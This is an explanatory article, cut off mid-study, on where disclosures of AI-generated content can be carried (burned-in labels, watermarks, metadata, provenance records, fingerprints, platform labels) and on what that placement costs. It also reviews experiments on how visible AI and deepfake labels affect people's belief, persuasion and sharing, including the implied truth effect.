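# In-band and out-of-band disclosure of AI involvement, and what each costs

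## Where a disclosure can be carried

An AI disclosure is any sign that AI was used to make a picture, a recording or a text. It can be a caption that people can read or a signal that only software can find. It can sit inside the content itself or beside it, elsewhere in the file or on the web page. AI companies, social media platforms and lawmakers have favoured different places, and the choice matters because content rarely stays where it was first put.

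Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a flooded street, gets a convincing picture of cars up to their windows in brown water, and posts it on a social media platform. A second user downloads it, takes a screenshot of it on a phone, and posts the screenshot on another platform with the name of a real town. The people who see it there have an interest in knowing that it isn't a photograph. Whether a disclosure still reaches them depends on where it was originally placed and whether each step preserved it.

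### The telephone origin of the terms

Engineers' name for this difference of place comes from the telephone. A long-distance network carries both conversations and the instructions for setting up, routing and ending each call. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) describes how the Bell System, AT&T's American network, had long sent these instructions, with minor exceptions, over the same channel as the conversation. A single tone, on or off, marked the status of a line, and combinations of two tones out of six stood for the digits of the number. Dahlbom and Ryan, in the same journal issue, call a system in-band when its signals lie within the frequency band of the customer's voice.

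This was economical, but the exchange at the far end acted on any signalling tone it received, whoever had made it. In the 1960s and 1970s some callers used "blue boxes", small tone generators that imitated the company's own signals. The caller dialled a free number and then played a 2600-hertz tone into the handset. The far exchange treated the tone as a hang-up and made the line ready for a new call, although the caller was still connected. The box then played the digit tones for the number the caller really wanted, and the bill showed a free call or nothing at all. Speech or music that happened to contain the tone could also cut off honest callers. Ritchie and Menard write that signalling at voice frequencies was "vulnerable to interference and susceptible to fraud".

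The remedy was to move the instructions onto a separate data link between exchanges, which no customer's handset could reach. The new system went into service between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago in May 1976. AT&T's internal manual *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling Intertoll Signaling Links* (1978) says that the separate links reduced blue-box fraud and could eliminate it completely in a network that used them throughout.

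One advantage of the old arrangement was that the arrival of the digits proved the voice line worked, because they had travelled down it. Once the digits travelled separately, the exchanges had to test the voice line before each call, because a correct instruction could now direct a call to a dead line.

An in-band disclosure is part of the pixels, sound or words themselves, so copying the content copies the disclosure too. Nothing has to tie it to the content, but anyone who can edit the content can try to imitate the disclosure or cover it up. An out-of-band disclosure is kept apart from the content, in the file's metadata, a separate record or the page that displays the content. It can be harder to fake, but somebody has to keep it attached to the right content. Telephone signaling involved the same tradeoff, but the Bell System could move it to a separate channel by converting its own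 exchanges one after another. Nobody owns the route from an image generator to a stranger's phone, so nobody can make that change for the whole route.

### Six carriers

Disclosures differ in where they sit and in who or what can perceive them. A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear without a tool, and a machine-readable mark is a sign that only software can detect. Together, the two distinctions form a grid with room for six carriers.

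| | In-band | Out-of-band |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible to people** | Burned-in label | Platform label |
| **Readable only by machines** | Watermark | Metadata; signed provenance record; fingerprint database |

A burned-in label on an image of a flooded street would be the words "AI-generated" in a corner, as part of the image itself. In a sound recording, it would be a spoken notice. A platform label might use the same words, but the website or app displays it with the post, and it is not part of the posted file.

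In AI, a watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content that software can detect. The crudest kind changes the last binary digit of certain pixel values, a difference too small to see. A 2024 report on synthetic content by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines watermarking as encoding information in the content itself "without using a separate channel", which is close to the telephone engineers' language.

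Metadata is information about a file stored within it, such as the date it was made and the tool that made it. Anyone with the right software can rewrite ordinary metadata. A signed provenance record is metadata about a file's origin and edits. It carries a digital signature that binds it to the file and reveals later tampering. The main standard for these records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials.

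With a fingerprint, the picture of the flooded street carries no mark. The company behind the generator computes a short code from the picture and stores it in a database. Someone who later comes across the picture computes the code again and looks for a match. Partnership on AI's *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods* distinguishes two kinds of code. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, so changing a single pixel defeats it. A perceptual hash still matches after minor changes, but the match is only probable.

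Two cells of the grid are easy to get wrong. A platform label is visible but out-of-band. It may appear next to the picture of the flooded street and look like part of it, but it belongs to the page, so a user who downloads the picture doesn't get the label. A watermark is in-band, and it may be present in every copy on every platform, but viewers can't see it and someone has to run a detector to find it. NIST points out that many schemes need their own detector, so a person with a suspicious picture might have to try one company's tool after another.

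The carriers also depend on one another. Platforms often use machine-readable marks to decide what to label, so when a mark is lost, the visible label may be lost too. The first platform in the example can label the flooded street because the file contains a record. The second platform receives a screenshot without that record, so it has much less evidence to use.

Software that examines a picture for accidental traces of AI generation falls outside the grid, because its result is a guess about the picture rather than something a person disclosed. Partnership on AI calls this method "derived" because it relies on signals that nobody put there on purpose. It may well identify the flooded street as AI-generated, but that would still not be a disclosure.

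### The hard case, and what survives a repost

Embedded metadata is the hardest disclosure to place in the grid. It is stored inside the file, and NIST describes it as packaged with the content so that the two travel together, but it is out-of-band if the test is whether it stays with the picture. People who share a picture do not always share the original file. A screenshot, for example, makes a new file from the displayed pixels, without the original metadata.

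A word-processor document can hold metadata about its origin, but copying a paragraph into an email leaves the metadata behind. NIST considers it generally impossible to make metadata follow raw text from one application to another. A disclosure can still follow the text as a watermark, which is a pattern in the words themselves, or as a record stored elsewhere that someone can look up using the words.

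A record stored outside the file is useless to anyone who cannot find it, even if the record is intact. NIST gives two ways to link the file to its record. One is a fingerprint, which lets the picture itself serve as the lookup key. The other is a watermark that holds an identifier for a record in a trusted database. This second method combines in-band and out-of-band disclosure. The watermark is sturdy but has little room for information, while the record it points to can be any length.

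The table shows which disclosures should survive four ordinary operations, based on how each carrier works and assuming nobody is trying to remove them. Real platforms often preserve less.

| Carrier | Copying the file | Re-encoding it | Screenshotting it | Sharing a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned-in label | Survives | Survives | Survives unless cropped out | Survives |
| Watermark | Survives | Usually survives, if designed for it | Often survives, if designed for it | Survives |
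| Metadata | Survives | Depends on the software | Lost | Stays in the hosted file, if the platform kept it |
| Signed provenance record | Survives | Lost or invalid, unless the software signs a new one | Lost | Stays with the hosted file, if the platform kept it |
| Fingerprint database | Still matches | Perceptual code usually matches; exact code fails | Perceptual code often matches; exact code fails | Still matches |
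| Platform label | Lost | Lost | Lost, unless it is in the frame | Survives |

Platforms commonly re-encode uploads, which means saving them again in another format, size or degree of compression. Ordinary compression can erase a crude watermark that changes the last digit of pixel values. If a watermark's pattern is spread through the whole image, re-encoding usually lowers the detector's confidence only a little. Burned-in labels are vulnerable too. NIST notes that a visible mark on a small part of a picture is easy to edit out, sometimes by accident. For example, a user who crops the picture of the flooded street to a square may unintentionally remove the corner containing the label.

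Sharing a link, unlike the other operations, makes no copy. The recipient opens the original post and sees whatever the platform displays there. This is the only kind of sharing that preserves a platform label, but if the recipient downloads the content, the downloaded copy will not carry the label.

A screenshot can also move a disclosure from one cell of the grid to another. If the second user captures the whole post, including the platform's label, that label is burned into the new picture and will survive further copying. However, it is weak evidence of AI involvement, since anyone can type the same words under a real photograph of a flood.

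By the time the flooded street reaches the second platform, the first platform's label and the signed record are gone. A burned-in label may remain if the generator added one and nobody cropped it out. Otherwise, disclosure depends on a watermark or a perceptual fingerprint, and on the second platform checking for it.

### Rival vocabularies

Regulators and researchers use several other pairs of terms for kinds of disclosure, most of which distinguish them by visibility alone. Partnership on AI (2023) uses "direct" for any disclosure presented to the viewer or listener. The group's later glossary describes "indirect" disclosure as not user-facing and mostly meant to inform the companies that build, host and distribute content. Direct disclosure therefore covers the entire top row of the grid, and indirect disclosure covers the entire bottom row. However, the glossary lists watermarks as indirect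 disclosure while defining them to include visible ones.

NIST's terms "overt" and "covert" are narrower because they apply only to watermarks, so they divide the in-band column. An overt watermark, such as a semi-transparent logo across a photograph, is a burned-in label, while a covert one is a watermark in the stricter sense.

California's AI Transparency Act distinguishes "manifest" from "latent" disclosures. The act defines manifest as "easily perceived, understood, or recognized by a natural person" and latent as present but not manifest, according to *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the act. Watermarks and metadata are both latent, although a watermark survives a screenshot and metadata does not. The bill would delete both terms, along with the duty to offer users a manifest disclosure. It was still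 pending in August 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, similarly distinguish "explicit" labels that people can perceive from "implicit" ones that software reads.

One pair of terms is closer to the in-band distinction. *A Multi-Level Strategy for Deepfake Content Moderation under EU Regulation* (Förster, Deck and colleagues, 2025) calls information inherent to the content a "mark" and information that online platforms add a "label". This separates platform labels from burned-in ones, which the other vocabularies group together. But the paper counts metadata among the marks, and even uses the term "metadata watermarking", while conceding that software can remove such a mark automatically. A reader who took "inherent to the content" literally would wrongly expect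 a metadata mark to survive the screenshot of the flooded street.

### The costs to compare

Every carrier has drawbacks. A disclosure may not reach the viewer, which is a constant weakness of the bottom row because a watermark is informative only if someone checks for it. A disclosure may also be lost on the way, as the table describes, or someone may forge it. Forgery can hurt people other than the viewer. NIST gives the example of illegal images that carry a false mark from a company's generator and get that company into legal trouble. A digital signature makes forgery harder, but it establishes only that the signer vouched for the record, not that the record is correct.

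Disclosures on some content can also mislead people about content that has none. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote both the California act and the bill to amend it, now argues that visible labels imply "that unlabeled content is authentic", whether or not it is. If the first platform labels most AI pictures, its users may come to trust the ones it misses, including a screenshot of the flooded street.

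The more durable a disclosure is, the greater the risk to privacy. Metadata can reveal when, where and by whom a picture was made, which is one reason platforms strip it. NIST observes that a watermark containing personal information is worse, because it is designed to persist and the user may not know it exists. Checking a disclosure can also expose the person who checks it. If a file's metadata points to a web address for further details, whoever runs that address can log its visitors.

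The remaining burden falls on the speaker. A burned-in label covers part of the picture, and making it larger and harder to remove spoils more of the picture. Any visible label may also change how people regard the person who posted the picture. California's act, as it stands, lets the user decide whether to add a manifest disclosure but requires the large AI companies it covers to include a latent one. That spares the speaker nearly all of the burden, but the viewer of the flooded street then depends on software that somebody else has to run.

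## Do visible labels change what people believe and share?

Suppose the first platform puts an "AI-generated" label under the picture of the flooded street. Some people will scroll past without seeing the label, and some will see it but not believe it. Others will accept that the picture is AI-made but still think the town flooded, since someone could use an AI-made picture to illustrate a real flood. The picture may also change someone's opinion on an issue such as spending on flood defences. Some viewers will share it whether or not they believe it.

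Studies of visible labels can measure five separate outcomes: whether people notice the label, believe the item is AI-made, believe its claim, are persuaded by it, and share it. Few experiments measure all five, and a report that labels "work" or "fail" often rests on just one. Broadly, most people accept a clear label, and labels often lower belief in the claim a little. The words "AI-generated" on their own have had little measurable effect on people's opinions or their willingness to share.

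### Noticing the label

In a 2024 survey by the Dais, a Canadian think tank, 82% of respondents said they wanted platforms to label synthetic media and deepfakes. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, reports that Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues found a similar wish among users in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025).

Lockhart and Tessono (2025), in *Human or AI?*, tested for the Dais whether labels made a difference in something close to a real feed. Their 2,472 participants, all living in Canada, installed a browser extension that rebuilt the first 50 posts of their own Facebook feed, and the researchers added two AI-generated posts. One group saw those posts without a label, another saw them with a small disclaimer at the top, and a third saw a full-screen warning that hid each post until the user removed it.

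People rated the small disclaimer about the same as no label at all. Of those who saw the disclaimer, 39% called the labelling effective and 39% called it ineffective, compared with 39% and 37% of those who saw no label. The absolute numbers mean little, since people oddly rated a missing label as effective, but the similarity between the two groups suggests the disclaimer made little difference. The full-screen warning did much better, with 60% calling it effective and 21% ineffective.

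The full-screen warning also kept many people from seeing the posts. The share who remembered one of them fell from 67% without a label to 43% with the warning, and for the other post from 46% to 39%. But among people who did remember a post, neither label changed how accurate they thought it was or how willing they were to share it. So the full-screen warning worked mainly by blocking the posts from view. A cover that didn't mention AI might have done as much, but the experiment didn't test one. The comparison among people who remembered the posts is also imperfect, because those who click through a warning may differ from those who merely scroll past.

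Other experiments made the label easier to notice than it would be in a feed. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, put a small banner under the image in a single post, and some participants still said in written comments that they had missed it at first glance. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed a warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before a video. They point out that real warnings are often subtle and may therefore have less effect. Results from such experiments are closer to a best case than to what happens when someone scrolls on a phone.

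### Believing that the item is AI-made

People usually believe a label that says who wrote a text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,601 Americans a short message supporting one of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. The researchers had generated every message with OpenAI's GPT-4o in June 2024 and edited it only to correct factual errors. They told some participants that the author was "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

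Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed it even though it was false. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Readers can't easily tell from the words alone who wrote a message, so most believe the label, even when it is false.

People watching a labelled video can check the label against what they see. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments, two with Americans (175 and 275 people) and one with 223 people in the United Kingdom. Participants watched a video in which someone seemed to confess to wrongdoing. Some watched a deepfake version after reading a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Of the people who read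 that warning, 69%, 82% and 60% in the three experiments respectively believed that the video was fake.

In each experiment, fewer than half of these believers mentioned the warning when they explained their answer, while between 61% and 80% mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. A better deepfake would have fewer defects to notice, which could make a true warning harder to believe. Clark and Lewandowsky also put the warning on genuine videos. In the second experiment this made people more inclined to think a real video was fake, but in the third it had no significant effect.

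Less explicit labels may help much less. Lockhart and Tessono cite a 2022 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which labels raised the share of people who could identify a deepfake only from 11% to 22%.

### Believing the claim

Process labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how content was made, while harm labels, such as "Misleading", warn of its effect, and content can warrant one without the other. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading.

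The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and 14 different posts. The control group saw a post with no label. Everyone else saw one of four banners, modelled on labels and policy language that platforms already used:

- "AI-Generated", for media "generated using artificial intelligence"
- "Artificial", for content that someone had "edited or digitally altered"
- "Manipulated", for media that someone had "altered, manipulated, or fabricated"
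- "False", for media that independent fact-checkers had reviewed

Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's main claim. The "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "Manipulated" by 0.27, and "False" by 0.23. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. These reductions are modest. If the answers follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.14 moves a typical person from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th, and a reduction of 0.27 moves them to about the 39th. The difference between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it, but the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" was not.

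Real labels differ in several ways at once, so the second experiment, in December 2023, tested their wording separately, with 4,356 participants and 29 posts. A banner could state that the image was "generated using artificial intelligence", that it was "edited or digitally altered", or that it "could mislead people". The "mislead" phrase appeared either alone or with one of the other two. On average, adding the AI phrase lowered belief in the claim by 0.18 standard deviations, the "altered" phrase by 0.12 and the "mislead" phrase by 0.14. The label that combined the AI and "mislead" phrases had the largest effect in either experiment, at 0.34. The two phrases did not strengthen each other's effect on belief, and their combined effect on the credibility of the image itself was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

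Every post in these experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. The experiments don't show how process labels affect accurate content, which matters because platforms and laws apply these labels to accurate content too.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used ordinary policy news instead. Their 3,861 participants came from a random sample of British addresses, so the results are a better guide to the whole population than results from volunteers on a survey site. Everyone read the same article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". Those readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's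 range, even though nothing in the label suggested a mistake.

Wang and colleagues had half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in the news before the article. They expected this to increase the penalty, but the penalty was 0.160 points smaller in that group, which implies very roughly 0.08 with the explanation and 0.24 without it. The researchers suggest that people were partly reacting to something unfamiliar and had no firm belief that AI gets things wrong.

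In a study from China, *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four of them accurate and four based on rumours that scientists had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red line above the text that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Oddly, the label lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by 0.209 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of the false ones.

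How much the label raised the credibility of false posts is less clear. Lin and Zhang report a coefficient of −0.922 for false posts without the label. The structure of their statistical model suggests this is an interaction term, which measures how much the label's effect differs between true and false posts. If so, the label made false posts about 0.7 points more credible, several times the effects in the British study.

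Lin and Zhang explain this by arguing that people associate machines with objectivity, so the label lends authority to a false statement that sounds factual. They argue that people also see AI as cold, which counts against the careful explanations in an accurate post. They add that public attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI marked down the accurate posts more heavily and, on the food topic, gave the false posts a smaller boost.

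Another possible explanation is that the label simply made people less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang chose their posts after a trial in which the accurate ones scored above 3.5 for credibility and the false ones between 1.5 and 2.5. Less certain readers would rate both sets closer to the middle of the scale, which alone would raise the false posts' scores. Because the study used four false posts on two topics, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

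Some researchers have found no significant effect on belief. Gallegos and colleagues saw no significant difference in how accurate people thought the policy messages were. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Yang (2024), who put an AI label on real examples of AI-generated misinformation and human-written content. The label had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility.

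### Known fakes that still influence people

Clark and Lewandowsky's participants were often influenced by a confession even when they knew it was fake. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official seemed to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess that someone had seen her eating meat. Viewers rated the person's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", the sensible answer if the only evidence is a fake.

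In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 2.14. With a warning, the average was 0.62. A control group, which watched a version where slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words, averaged −0.29. Compared with that control, the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. This is a far bigger effect than any banner under an image has had, but warned viewers still rated Carter clearly guiltier than the control group did.

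The video influenced even people who accepted that it was fake. In the first experiment, 54% of them still judged Carter guilty based on what he seemed to say, compared with 12% of the control group. In the later experiments, the figures for people who accepted that the video was fake were 45% and 50%. People who had read the warning in the first experiment also rated Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

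These subgroups were small, between 30 and 52 people, and the set-up was unusual because participants had to judge a fictional man from a fake video within the fiction. Some may have treated the confession as true within the story, even though the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation showed this confusion.

Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, repeated the test with two groups of 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning went further than a process label by adding that "the content is likely to be false". It reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but that belief remained well above the level among people who saw no video. Those people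 never heard the accusation, so some of the remaining difference may be suspicion that any accusation would cause.

In the second of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. The warning and the damaging introduction together cut the video's influence by only about half. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people want a complete account of an event. A warning removes the culprit from the story without supplying another, so people keep using the version they have. The picture of the flooded street may have less lasting influence, because someone who learns that it is fake can conclude that there was no flood.

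Deepfakes may harm real politicians too. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which manipulated clips lowered support for the politicians they targeted, even when viewers suspected the clips were fake. Fact-checks did not fully undo the damage.

Clark and Lewandowsky also tried a general warning, which asked people to be aware that deepfake videos exist. It did not make viewers more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it cut the guilt rating to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the rating for a genuine video of the same confession from 2.18 to 1.49. The researchers recommend against general warnings because such warnings weaken real evidence along with fake evidence.

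### Being persuaded

People can doubt a message and still be persuaded by it, so Gallegos and colleagues asked participants how strongly they supported a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message about it. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of a message's effect. Messages with the AI label raised support by 1.04 points less than messages with the human label, but that difference was not significant either. Only older participants responded clearly more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

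The label described the source as an "expert AI model", wording that no platform uses, and "expert" may have offset any distrust that "AI" caused. Few people had firm views on the topics, and the messages relied on evidence and argument. Gallegos and colleagues say that labels may weaken such messages less than they would weaken personal or emotional appeals.

In the British study, the label also had no detectable effect on support for the policy, universal basic income. It did make people slightly less interested in learning about the policy, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that support depends on longer-held political views, which one article is unlikely to shift with or without a label. That makes the British study a weaker test of persuasion than the American one, in which the messages did change people's minds.

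The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes three studies by Ji and Zhang of texts that correct false health information. An "AI-written" label made these texts less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect. Labeling all AI-written text could therefore weaken efforts to correct misinformation.

A much larger body of research compares AI and human communicators. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did equally well at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing what people said they intended to do. This is consistent with labels having a weak effect on persuasion, but the evidence is indirect because the meta-analysis compared communicators, not the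 same message with and without a label.

### Sharing

In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels as a group lowered people's stated willingness to share a post by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. The "AI-Generated" label alone had effects of 0.04 and 0.07, neither distinguishable from zero, and it didn't significantly change liking or commenting. In the first experiment, the reduction came from "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False", the labels that didn't mention AI directly.

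So the label that platforms use most often made people believe a misleading post slightly less but left them about as willing to share it. People share things because they are funny, striking or relevant to their friends, and a picture of cars up to their windows in brown water is striking whether or not AI made it. This may even be a good result if a platform only wants to inform people, but it is a poor one if the aim is to slow the spread of fakes.

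The other studies also found little effect on sharing. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labels didn't change people's intention to share the policy messages. In the Canadian study, neither the small disclaimer nor the full-screen warning made people who remembered a post less willing to share it, although the full-screen warning did reduce the number of people who saw it.

Warnings about falsehood have done better. Lockhart and Tessono describe an experiment in which Gruzd, Mai and Soares (2024) showed 1,500 people false claims about the war in Ukraine on a simulated Facebook page. Some posts had a footnote and others had a blur filter. Both reduced engagement, with no significant difference between them. Compared with the Canadian result, this suggests that a small notice can change behaviour if it addresses truth, and that wording matters more than size. The comparison is tentative,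 however, because the two experiments used different posts and people.

The wording of a warning may also matter. In an experiment with 317 social media users in China, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, concrete wording in deepfake warnings lowered engagement with the posts.

Most of this evidence is what people say they would do. Wittenberg and colleagues expect such answers to correlate with real behaviour but acknowledge that they may not match it. Whether labelled posts lose likes and views on real platforms is a separate question, and it matters more to the people who post.

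### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what people infer from a process label. The label describes the content's origin, but people usually want to know whether the content is true, so they use its origin to guess. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how much each label had helped them judge whether the content was true or false. On average, participants found every label at least somewhat helpful, including "AI-Generated", which doesn't address truth. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a source label "supplies a category" but offers no evidence about the item.

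People understand the terms used in labels. According to Lockhart and Tessono, Epstein and colleagues (2023) asked participants in five countries which of nine terms suited different kinds of content. Participants applied "AI-generated" to things made with AI and reserved "manipulated" and "deepfake" for things meant to mislead. People have trouble, however, judging an actual post when the label is their only clue.

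The guess then depends on what readers think AI is like. Wittenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which an "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false news headlines, because readers assumed that AI had made up the whole story. Someone who thinks of AI as an impartial machine might make the opposite guess, as Lin and Zhang suspect their participants did with the false posts. A label that describes the AI as an expert may prompt both trust and distrust. Distrust of AI happens to lead readers to the right judgment when a post is misleading, but it also makes them doubt accurate posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* lists reduced belief in true claims among the drawbacks researchers have reported.

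A label's effect also depends on the content around it. The eye-tracking paper cites an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed the profiles were a mix of AI and human writing. Social media feeds present such a mix, which an experiment with a single post can't reproduce.

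The samples also differ in country, in recruitment and above all in date. The American, British, Chinese and Canadian studies of labels on posts, articles and messages all collected their data between October 2023 and November 2024. In the British study, 53% of the people asked had heard at most a small amount about generative AI or weren't sure. Many more people have used it since. If unfamiliarity caused part of the accuracy penalty, as Wang and colleagues think, the same label might carry a smaller penalty today. People might also have learned to ignore the label.

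### Beside the picture or inside it

Almost all of these experiments tested labels that sat beside, above or in front of the content.

| Study | Content | Label | Where people met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI images in posts | "AI-Generated", "Manipulated" and others | Small banner under the image |
| Lockhart and Tessono | AI-generated Facebook posts | AI disclaimer or warning | Top of the post, or covering it |
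| Lin and Zhang | Science posts, true and false | "detected as being generated by AI" | Red line above the text |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy messages | "expert AI model" | Survey's description of the message |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | "generated by ChatGPT" | Last line of the article, with an icon |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Video of a confession | "flagged as a deepfake video" | Before the video |
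| Spearing and colleagues | Video of an accusation | "flagged as a deepfake", "likely to be false" | Before the video |

None of these studies tested a label burned into a picture or video. The British study comes closest to in-band disclosure, because its disclosure sentence was part of the article and anyone who copied the whole page would copy it too. But the sentence came at the end, so readers saw it only after reading the article, and anyone who copied just the first few paragraphs would leave it out.

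The gap matters because a burned-in label could work quite differently. People may be more likely to notice it because it sits where they are already looking. In a video it can stay on screen throughout, so viewers see the confession and the label together, whereas Clark and Lewandowsky's participants read a warning before watching a minute or two of persuasive footage. It is unclear whether a constant reminder would do more to weaken the confession's influence or whether people would stop seeing it after a few seconds.

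People may also trust the two kinds of label differently, because a banner under a post appears to come from the platform, while words inside a picture could have been added by anyone. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that future studies compare warnings from different sources, such as the creator, the platform, a fact-checker or the police. That comparison is especially important for burned-in labels, because someone who sees the picture of the flooded street on the second platform may find the words in its corner with no banner to confirm them.

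Choosing a label's size is harder when the label is part of the picture than when it sits beside it. In Canada, the small label failed and the one that covered the whole post got people's attention, but users could remove that cover with a click. They can't do that with a label burned into the picture, and these experiments don't show how much of the picture such a label must cover before people notice it. It is also unclear how to label sound, since listeners who join a recording halfway through miss a spoken notice at the start, and repeating it would interrupt listeners who have already heard it.

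## What labels on some items do to the items without one

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled posts. An unlabelled fake may be more convincing in a feed with many labelled ones than on a platform without labels.

### Warnings and implied truth

Researchers first measured this kind of side effect with fact-checkers' warnings. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) gave that name to the way warnings on some items increase belief in the items without one. In the summer of 2017, they showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half true and half fabricated. A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, six of the twelve false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had begun using after the 2016 election. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the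 researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

The warning lowered ratings by 0.032 for the headlines that carried it. Headlines without a warning were rated 0.011 higher than the same headlines in the control group, and the increase was about the same for false headlines as for true ones. Both effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the notice. But the increase was about a third the size of the decrease, and on a real platform far more false headlines go without a warning than get one.

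Pennycook and colleagues attribute the effect to ambiguity, since a headline may lack a warning because fact-checkers found it to be true or because they never checked it. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines like this one are true, and that fact-checkers catch 40% of the false ones and make no mistakes. Of 100 such headlines, 20 get a warning, all of them false. Of the remaining 80, 50 are true, so the reader should give an unwarned headline a 62.5% chance of being true. The researchers' formal model shows that a rational reader will adjust in this direction whatever the starting belief.

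The model also implies a remedy. If fact-checkers mark the true headlines they check as well as the false ones, a missing mark means only that nobody has checked. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 1,568 social media users willing to share political content there. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp across three quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines. Participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline, and the table shows their answers for the false ones.

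| Group | Would share false headlines with a stamp | Would share false headlines without a stamp |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% |

People became more willing to share unstamped false headlines when only "FALSE" stamps were used. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed that increase and led to a slight decrease. It also reduced the share of people who believed that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, from 38.3% with "FALSE" stamps alone to 16.0% with both kinds.

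### From implied truth to implied authenticity

The implied authenticity effect is the AI-label equivalent of the implied truth effect, and it makes unlabelled items seem more likely to be real. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the same worry about manipulated media and called it an "implied un-manipulated effect". The absence of a fact-checker's warning could reasonably suggest that a claim is true, but an AI label is about origin, so its absence suggests at most that a picture came from a camera. The picture can still mislead, as when a genuine photograph of a flood has the wrong town in its caption.

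Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for the effect with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six had genuine photographs from news outlets, and six had AI-made or altered images that a German news agency's fact-checkers had identified, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

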